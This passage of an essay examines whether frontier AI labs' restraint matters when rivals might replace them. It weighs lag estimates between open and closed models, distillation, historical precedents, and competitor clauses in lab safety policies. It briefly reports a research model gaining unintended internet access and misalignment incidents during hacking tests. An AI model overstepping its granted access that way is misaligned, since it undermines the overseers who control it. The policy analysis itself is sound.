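When someone else would do all the harm anyway, Glover thought it important to consider side effects. George's refusal might encourage other chemists to refuse, and his acceptance might make the work more respectable. Glover was less impressed by people who refuse only to avoid personal involvement in wrongdoing. On his approach, whether a lab should pause therefore depends largely on how the pause would influence others.

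Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought it a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but together they killed him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Lawyers who use the NESS test likewise call each of the two shots a cause.

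Parfit did think replaceability can matter, though. In another of his examples, four people must stand on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. One of the four could instead save ten people elsewhere alone, and a fifth person is ready to take the empty place. Parfit thought that this rescuer should go, because the miners will be saved either way, but the ten will be saved only if the rescuer goes.

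A lab that believes others would build the same AI anyway should apply this reasoning to the benefits as well as the harms. If a rival's model would arrive just as soon, so would the cures and inventions the lab promises, and the lab can't count them as benefits of its own work. Its researchers might then do more good by working on something nobody else would do.

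## How quickly others have followed, in AI and earlier technologies

When one AI company has made an advance, others have usually matched it within a year, and often within a few months. Estimates of the gap vary widely because people measure different things. Nearly all of them describe how far a follower trails a leader that keeps going, but an actor considering holding back needs to know how long the follower would take if the leader stopped.

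### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of its data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

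Epoch AI's method also counts the lag only from when a closed model's score is beaten. Suppose a closed model reaches a certain score in January, nobody beats it until June, and an open model matches it in September. Epoch AI would call this a lag of three months, although the open model took eight months to match the closed one. A lab that wants to know how long a particular follower would need to replace its model should use the eight-month figure.

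Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low for two other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. And the leading closed labs don't always release their best models, so outsiders can't include them in the comparison.

Epoch AI also found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so this comparison and the open-weight one cover many of the same companies. The Chinese lag is probably longer partly because the data go back to 2023, when Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models.

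DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, is the clearest example of how much the estimated lag depends on the method. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model on nine benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers its ability to hack computer systems. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own estimate, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

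| Source of the estimate | Basis | How far V4 Pro trails, in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's test results, as CAISI reads them | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | About 2 |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek, quoted by CFR | Its own overall judgement | 3 to 6 |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | A long simulated attack on a company's network | More than 7 |
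| CAISI | Nine benchmarks, some of them private | About 8 |

Estimated lags are longer on tests that are harder to prepare for. On a well-known public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 96. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A claim that a rival is only two months behind may therefore depend on who chose the tests.

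Converting a gap in scores into a time lag requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent, from Stanford University's annual AI report, which could represent a week's progress or a year's. Such gaps also shrink automatically as both models approach full marks. CAISI's scale avoids this shrinkage by accounting for how hard each task is. On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, and every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

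The gap can also close for one skill while staying wide for another. In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in tests of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that K3 ranked third in the world for general ability, and quoted a China specialist who called the American lead "narrow and fragile".

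A week after K3's release, government testers at UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to build attacks. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The relevant lag for a safety decision is the lag in the dangerous skill, and the headlines about K3 were about a different skill.

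### From first appearance to first equivalent

Particular capabilities are easier to date than averages. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on September 12, 2024, and released the full version on December 5. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after the preview and less than seven weeks after the full release. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

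Open models took longer to match GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0 and gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released eight and a half months later on April 20, 2026, a score of 151.6. CAISI independently judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released the same month as Kimi K2.6, was about as capable as GPT-5. But Epoch AI's margins of error for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 overlap almost completely, so an earlier open model may already have matched GPT-5.

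In hacking, how far others lag depends on what counts as catching up. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three months later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. A criminal who can make ten attempts may not mind the difference. But the simulated network had no defenders, and nine failed attempts on a real company could give the attacker away.

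The nearest follower is usually another American company. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. When an American lab argues that China would build the same thing anyway, it is therefore citing a rival that is generally further behind than its domestic competitors. Those competitors could replace the lab sooner than China could, but American law could restrain them.

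### What happened when companies held back in 2026

Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find security holes in software without human help. It held back the public release and gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, who used it to find and fix flaws.

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 available to developers on April 23, so a rival had a model with comparable hacking skills on the market within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. But OpenAI must have done most of the work on GPT-5.5 before that announcement, so the release shows how close OpenAI already was, rather than that OpenAI released it to fill a gap Anthropic had left.

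Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. By then other models could find flaws too, so we can't tell from the count how much the partners' head start contributed. Disclosure can also help attackers. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

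Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had shown AI models to be strategically important tools, and that many policymakers were becoming more open to acting. If he is right, the episode supports the view that a leading company can persuade others. But policymakers were probably responding more to what the model could do than to Anthropic's decision to hold it back.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. Competitors kept going, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2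 on November 9. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model.

Rivals carried on during the pause and OpenAI was back within weeks, but these events are poor evidence that restraint is pointless or that it does little to set a company back. Eleven days is very short compared with the months it takes to prepare a model, and Anthropic had probably planned its November release well before OpenAI stopped. Nobody outside the companies knows when Fable 5.2 would have come out without the pause. Rivals also had little reason to change their plans for a pause that might end at any moment. A better test would need a pause long enough for a competitor to overtake, and a record of what that competitor had planned beforehand.

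Withholding a model also differs from never training it. OpenAI's researchers could still learn from GPT-6.1 Astra and use those lessons in its successor. Shelving it therefore delayed the harm customters might have done with it, but may not have slowed the company's progress much.

### Followers that learn from the leader

Every lag measured so far comes from a case where a leader had already gone first. In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is right, some of the progress that "would happen anyway" depends on the leader going first.

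Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. They needed to pay for each answer only once, however often they reused it.

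Some of the collecting has been covert. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, although DeepSeek and Moonshot have produced some of China's strongest models. The figures cover only what Anthropic detected on its own service, but they suggest that the amount a company copies is a poor guide to the quality of its models.

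The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee concluded in a November report (2026) that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

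Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) similarly calls it a "widely accepted industry technique". Distillation isn't illegal, and companies elsewhere use it too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Whether it is fair doesn't affect the replacement lag, because a follower that copies lawfully depends on the leader just as much as one that steals.

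The evidence that distillation has a large effect is mostly indirect. Just Security cites figures from late 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. It also reports a suggestion by the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come so close to American ones with so much less computing power. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as one of several ways Chinese developers make up for a shortage of chips. More efficient training methods could also explain the Chinese labs' results.

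Since early 2025, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by a consistent few months. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that a cycle of copying explains this steady lag better than independent research would. But companies that read the same published research and buy hardware on a similar schedule could progress at the same rate, which would also keep the lag steady without anyone copying outputs.

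The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's weak hacking results fit the claim that Moonshot distilled American models. The public versions of those models have safeguards that block many hacking requests, so there would be less to copy. That is plausible, but Moonshot may have put less effort into K3's hacking ability, and no one has published a comparison that separates these explanations.

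If a follower depends even moderately on the leader, the observed lag understates how long the follower would take without it. Suppose a follower needs eight months to match a new model if it can train on the model's outputs, and twelve if it can't. An observer who watches the leader go ahead will measure a lag of eight months, a third less than the follower would take if the leader held back. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 was American, so nobody has yet seen how quickly a Chinese lab reaches a new level without an American model ahead of it.

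Anthropic makes a related point when it urges democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Chinese developers would build the same models nearly as fast if Anthropic stopped. The claim is easier to believe of American competitors with their own large research programmes. Anthropic could also make its followers less dependent on it without stopping, by limiting who can use its models.

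### Inventions made more than once

Much older evidence for inevitability comes from *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), in which sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the patent office about the telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions depend on what a culture already knows as well as on individual ability, so once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will probably build a steamboat.

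The list shows that being first often matters little when several people are working on the same problem. It can't show how often that is the case, because Ogburn and Thomas left out inventions that had only one inventor. They also had to decide what counted as the same invention, and a broader definition makes the list longer.

Lists like this one are also biased in the other direction. The sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in 1961 that scientists often abandon a project when they learn that someone else has finished it. Such lists omit these scientists, although they are the people who would have replaced the first inventor.

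In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to think about the missing cases. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of a thousand apples. Nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples, one man reaches for each of another 368, and two or more men reach for each of the remaining 264. For any one man, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody else reaches for his apple. So even when simultaneous discovery is very common, any particular discoverer may have had no replacement.

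Duplication is likelier in frontier AI than in Price's model, where researchers choose blindly, because AI companies know roughly what their rivals are building and deliberately pursue the same thing. But there are few such companies, and a government can find them. The inventors on the 1922 list were mostly trying to succeed, so their record is weak evidence of what happens when everyone developing a technology has been asked, or ordered, to stop.

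### Technologies that people resisted

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts challenges claims of inevitability with a list of technologies that people have held back despite strong reasons to pursue them. The list includes human cloning, some genetic engineering and various kinds of medical research. One example is a vaccine against strep A bacteria, which kill about half a million people a year. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. This case shows that restraint can last for decades, though it may not always be wise.

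Jeffrey Heninger later wrote case studies for AI Impacts on geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the incentive to run a challenge trial was enormous and many countries could have done so. British researchers first infected volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had already authorised several vaccines tested in ordinary trials. No government or company had run a challenge trial early enough to make a difference, probably because doctors and regulators in different countries had similar ideas about ethics.

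Germany closed its last nuclear reactors in 2023 while China was building dozens. Nuclear power can accurately be listed as a resisted technology, because some countries rejected it, or as an inevitable one, because others went ahead. Anyone who cites such a case therefore has to say whether they mean restraint by one country or by all of them.

natezsharpe, in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, adds the treaties that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and nuclear weapons in orbit, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules after pausing some experiments on DNA. He is careful about how far these examples go. Nuclear testing moved underground, and there was little money to be made from any of the banned weapons. AI offers far larger rewards than most of the technologies on his list, and checking compliance would probably be harder than watching for a nuclear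 explosion.

These lists have a selection problem that mirrors the one in the 1922 list. People notice technologies that were resisted for a long time and forget campaigns that failed after a year. Some technologies may also be on the lists because few people wanted them. Few people want to clone themselves, so the absence of human clones is weak evidence that society could hold back something that billions of people use. A technology can also leave the list at any time. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, defying a widespread norm. A Chinese court sent him to prison and no rush of imitators followed, so the norm limited the damage though it failed to prevent the first case.

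### The German bomb

The race to build an atomic bomb began with a fear of Germany that turned out to be mistaken. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany had a uranium research programme by the following spring. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German scientists had started early and included some of the best physicists in the world.

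In early 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and reduced its support for the work. The United States, which feared a German bomb, set up the Manhattan Project that summer, just after Germany had stopped making a serious effort to build one. In November 1944 Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

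The Manhattan Project continued after the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 once he learned this. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled asking colleagues why they stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and others thought it could save American lives in the war with Japan. Whether or not these were good reasons, they were not why most of these colleagues had joined. A project that starts because of a claim about a rival can continue for other reasons once that claim no longer holds.

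Someone else might still have built a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, four years after the first American test, but its scientists had closely copied an American design that spies gave them. The physicist Georgy Flerov also noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this must mean the Americans were working on a bomb. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), reports estimates that the Soviet Union could have built its own by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. By these estimates, the intelligence shortened the lag by two or three years, not counting any time saved by the urgency that Hiroshima gave the Soviet programme.

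How much such a lag matters depends on the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that nobody "won" electricity or the car in any lasting sense, and treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. On this view, a country two years behind in AI would have somewhat worse AI, just as it might have somewhat worse aircraft. The essay allows one exception for AI, a system that rapidly improves itself. Amodei changed his mind about pacing because AI now helps to build its successors. That makes the exception more relevant, although it is still unclear how large an advantage a lead of a few months would give.

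### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest historical case for people who favour restraint. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. Around the time the Soviet Union joined the treaty, its leadership expanded the Soviet programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, according to Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

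American restraint failed to stop the Soviet Union. The treaty had no inspections, so Soviet leaders could cheat at little risk, and many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that the United States encouraged this belief by using FBI double agents to pass Moscow false information about secret American weapons work. If so, the Soviet Union never responded to American restraint, because its officials didn't believe it was real.

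It is much less certain that the US renunciation of biological weapons caused the Soviet programme to expand. Soviet scientists were also pressing for money to catch up in molecular biology, and a continuing American programme would have given them another argument for funding. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear ones, so the case is a poor guide to what a company or government would do with a technology it considered decisive.

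The Soviet weapons would probably have existed whatever Nixon decided, but they did not replace American ones. If the United States had kept its programme, two countries would have been producing anthrax, and it could have leaked from the laboratories of either.

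## AI company safety policies that depend on competitors

Most frontier developers publish a safety policy, a voluntary document describing the dangers the company tests its models for and the safeguards it will use. Some of these policies let the company do less if its competitors do less. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found such provisions, explicit or implied, in at least six of the thirteen policies published by October 2025. Such a provision is an inevitability claim made in advance, because the company announces that it will treat a rival's dangerous model as a reason to relax its own precautions.

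### Anthropic drops a promise

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, where Williams and colleagues also work), the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

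The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before using it. The 2024 version had a much broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The stated reason was that the risk Anthropic added would be "small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate.

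On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the general commitment with version 3.0 of its policy. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect in July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do but won't promise to do alone. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers of AI that could automate AI research protect their models even from thieves backed by the most capable states. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, monitor its internal AI development closely and publish what it finds.

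Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

This is the comparison version of the argument, and it depends on how much influence Anthropic has. As the example of Larch and Quill showed, a careful project usually adds to the risk from a careless one unless it displaces that project or makes it safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change with a different claim. He told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models. That is closer to full replacement, in which a pause achieves nothing.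 Evidence that rivals would carry on supports Kaplan's claim, but it doesn't show that a pause would make things worse.

### What Anthropic has to show

The policy defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" excludes risks that rivals would stop posing if Anthropic asked them to, and risks that exist only because rivals are copying Anthropic.

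Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If the company concludes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, the report must cover four more topics: how Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

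The last topic resembles the failing firm's search for another buyer, since the company must account for its efforts to find a better outcome. Those efforts include its dealings with other developers, though Anthropic isn't required to have asked any of them to wait. The first topic has a bigger gap, because comparing current and future models shows what rivals could do, but the argument depends on what they would do if Anthropic held back. The European Commission made a similar mistake about Olympic Air when it relied heavily on evidence that the owner could afford to keep the airline going.

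Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve it too. This is a real check, because the trustees hold no stock in the company and so don't profit from a release. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the role was major, and nobody outside Anthropic's governance has to agree, whereas a merging company has to persuade an authority it did not choose.

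Relying on marginal risk doesn't trigger an outside review either. Anthropic must commission one only if a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review. So if Anthropic argued that its model added little to the danger of biological weapons because a rival's model was just as dangerous, no outsider would have to check the argument unless the trust requested a review or the report met both conditions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements.

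### A promise to delay that depends on proof

Anthropic still promises in Appendix A of the policy to delay in some circumstances. The most important is when it is in the lead. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

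A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. It may not be obvious when a model reaches this threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that an earlier version of the threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and that ruling it out took more subjective judgment than the company would have liked.

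The requirement for clear evidence reverses the burden of proof used in the failing-firm defense. Suppose Anthropic has such a model and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival will match it within six months. A 60 percent chance of keeping the lead is hardly clear evidence, so the promise to delay doesn't apply. If Anthropic instead had to prove that a rival would soon catch up, as a failing firm has to prove that it will soon close, 40 percent would not be enough and it would have to delay, even though the evidence is the same.

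Anthropic can also leave this commitment much more easily than it can come under it, because the promise takes effect only on clear evidence of a lead but ends once Anthropic no longer *believes* its lead is significant. The policy doesn't define "soon". On Epoch AI's index, no model since GPT-4 has led for much more than three months, so if "soon" means within six months, the promise would not have covered any recent leader. That could change if AI that automates research lets one company pull ahead.

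Anthropic's second promise covers the case where its competitors are careful. Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary, if it has strong evidence that all competitors who have or will soon have a highly capable model can show they have contained the risk. This promise would not take effect if even one of those competitors were secretive. In the third case, where a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily delay.

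These promises don't cover the case people worry about most, in which a less careful rival is close behind or nobody knows how close it is. Under the policy, Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

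But outsiders can't hold a company to something it is merely free to do. Amodei went further in November, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, and he attached no condition about competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for version 3. If stopping alone leaves AI development to careless developers, it would still do so if Anthropic believed that AI could not be built safely.

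### What the Risk Reports have relied on

In its first report under the new policy, Anthropic did not need the marginal-risk argument that rivals would cause the same harm, because it considered the absolute risk low. The *Risk Report* (February 2026) distinguishes the risk that Anthropic's systems add to everyone else's from the risk that the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. On both measures, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people with limited resources to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the other dangers it examined as low or very low.

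Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) likewise bases its case about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend) on eight claims about the company's own models, safeguards and analysis, none of which concerns competitors. In a later document on two new models, Anthropic said it now rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low rather than very low, because incidents during hacking tests had made it less certain. A low rating still wouldn't trigger the four extra topics. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the August report's treatment of both absolute and marginal risk, but thinks the trust, which didn't request an outside review of that report, should at least request one next time.

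The ratings matter because Anthropic itself decides when the risk is high, and it doesn't have to defend a claim about its rivals while it rates the risk as low. A doubtful low rating therefore also delays the point at which it must defend that claim. The evaluation group METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of the risk from automated research as very low. The rating could still be right, since the criticism is of the argument for it. METR (2026) also published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report, so the outside scrutiny seems to have had some effect.

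The February report's discussion of acceleration contains better evidence about rivals. Anthropic acknowledges that competitors may train on its models' outputs, learn from studying the models, or benefit from leaked secrets. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the field, and its chip orders encourage manufacturers to make more. Anthropic may therefore help others build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It isn't sure that acceleration is harmful overall, partly because acceleration might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Still, it calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings.

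These effects should change the baseline in any marginal-risk analysis. Suppose rivals' models carry a 3 percent risk of catastrophe, and a third of that risk exists only because Anthropic sped up their development. The risk that would have existed anyway is then 2 percent, and Anthropic is responsible for the other percentage point as well as for the risk from its own models. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to make this adjustment.

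Anthropic counts benefits more carefully, trying to include only those that the rest of the industry wouldn't provide, such as safety methods that others copy, advice to policymakers and extra support for scientists. It expects this part of the report to become "more load-bearing" if the risks rise. For now it lists examples without estimating the size of the benefits, so readers can't tell how much risk they would outweigh.

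### The clauses at other companies

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The section allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer creates or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

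This puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, and it requires a rival's system to exist already, whereas Anthropic's 2024 exception also covered rivals about to pass a threshold. The weakest condition is the promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and the rival's scored 40, OpenAI could drop from 90 to 41 and still keep that promise. Only the separate judgment about overall risk would prevent that.

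Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept the view that some measures work only if the whole industry uses them. It may also relax its protections against model theft if public models with weaker security are about equally capable.

Some dangers can be reduced by one company acting alone, while others require every company to act. If five companies have interchangeable models and a thief needs only one, protecting one model achieves little. But if each company's model might escape its developer's control, a company that prevents this removes one of five separate dangers, whatever the other four do. The Dutch Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to emissions when it rejected the state's argument that the Dutch share was tiny.

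Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, uses a test very close to the but-for test. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". This creates the same problem as the two fires. If Meta and a competitor each release a model that is enough on its own to help someone build a certain weapon, the weapon would still be possible if only one of them had been released, so neither model is critical. American tort law has an exception for this case, and Meta could add one by asking whether its model would be critical if the other did not exist.

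Under their policies, Microsoft and Amazon consider how much a model adds to the tools people already have, which may include competitors' models. xAI had also published a safety framework by October 2025, but Williams and colleagues did not include it among the six.

### When matching a rival adds nothing

Williams and colleagues accept that comparisons with a baseline are often sensible, and that maintaining a safeguard that makes nobody safer seems wasteful. But they object that a company can rarely know that its safeguard makes nobody safer. It would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add no meaningful risk.

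Comparing models' capabilities is difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections because it couldn't tell whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and can be wrong about their own. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its filters and downgraded a verdict from February. An outsider assessing Anthropic's safeguards during those months would have had little chance of noticing the gap.

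The third step depends on how the harm comes about. Suppose a terrorist wants help with a biological weapon and one company's model will already provide it. A second company adds no risk by lowering its safeguards if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely, since two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

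For accidents, the argument fails more simply, because one company's accidents add to another's instead of replacing them. Suppose a poorly safeguarded chatbot gives one user in a million fatal medical advice each year, and two companies have 200 million users each. If only the first company is careless, about 200 people die each year. If the second relaxes its safeguards to match, about 400 do.

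Relaxing safeguards may also expose a company to lawsuits. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five owners liable. A company that removes a safeguard it once thought necessary would also struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the danger.

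A European transport principle requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. A competitor clause can instead make the least careful developer the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues point out that no aviation regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more people.

### Weights that are already public

The argument is strongest for open-weight models. A developer may claim that releasing a model's weights adds little risk because similar weights are already public. The public model already exists and nobody can take it back, so the developer doesn't have to predict a rival's plans. Anyone can download it and compare the two models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies make this comparison when they decide how well to protect a model from theft.

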